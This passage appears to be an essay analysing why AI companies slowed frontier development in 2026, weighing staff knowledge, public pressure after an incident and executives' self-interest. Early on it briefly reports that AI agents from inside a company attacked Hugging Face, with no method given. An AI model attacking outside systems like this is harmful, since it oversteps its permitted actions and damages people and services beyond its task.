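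Mills relied on anonymous sources, who may be more worried than their colleagues, but the companies did not dismiss their concerns. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even at a cost, and added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". That is also a good reply to Musk's suggestion that companies continue research but withhold the results. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from inside a company, and a developer can use an unreleased model to build the next one without the public knowing.

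Several of the employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety. A chief executive had signed alongside them in July, but they were evidently still unsure what he would do in a particular case.

### Did informed staff make restraint possible?

One reading of 2026 is that years of teaching people about AI risk finally had an effect. Staff at rival companies understood the danger in similar terms, and when executives wanted to act, they had people who could tell them how to use the extra time. A frightened public would not have proposed embedded evaluators or perplexity limits on its own.

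Amodei describes another way staff can influence companies. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, people who have learned to care about safety can get companies to compete on safety to hire them. Zvi likes this but suspects that some candidates mention safety mainly to please Anthropic, so rivals may overestimate how much it matters to recruits. Amodei also has an interest in believing that his company improves the others.

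The companies may instead have acted because of incidents and public pressure, and the timing supports this. Many employees had understood the main risks in 2024, but only thirteen people signed the "Right to Warn" letter. About ninety times as many signed in July 2026, shortly after the Hugging Face attack. Coxon and Amodei both cited the attack, and neither of Amodei's two reasons for changing his mind was pressure from his staff. The public was worried even before OpenAI disclosed what had happened. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) includes a photograph of a "Stop the AI Race" march in San Francisco on 11 July.

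The companies probably acted when they did because of the attack, but their staff's knowledge explains much of what they chose to do. Similarly, engineers had understood the fault at Davis-Besse before the Three Mile Island accident, but the industry built INPO only afterwards.

#### The charge of self-interest

Some critics think both readings give too little weight to money. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but objects that Anthropic was leading the race when it proposed slowing it. A limit on everyone's speed can protect the company in the lead. He thinks the industry should not regulate itself.

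Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, made a similar complaint about Amodei's proposed law. He argued that only the largest companies could afford the lawyers it would require, and that Amodei had not explained who would restrain the officials with power to stop a model. The proposal would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so it would not apply to most start-ups. But it could make catching up harder for small companies, which would benefit Anthropic.

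Self-interest plausibly explains some of what the executives proposed, particularly rules that would bind their rivals. It explains the staff's position less well, because employees who own shares in their company would probably lose money if it stopped training new models, as some of Mills's sources wanted. A leader can also profit from a warning that is true, so the better response to a conflict of interest is to have someone else check the claim. This is a reason to give independent evaluators more access than they have had so far.

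Anthropic's decision in January may help distinguish between these explanations. The company has promised to extend the pretraining delay if its safety and security work is not ready. A further delay would hurt the company more than the first, particularly if Google or OpenAI had released a better model by then, and there may be no new incident to build support for it.
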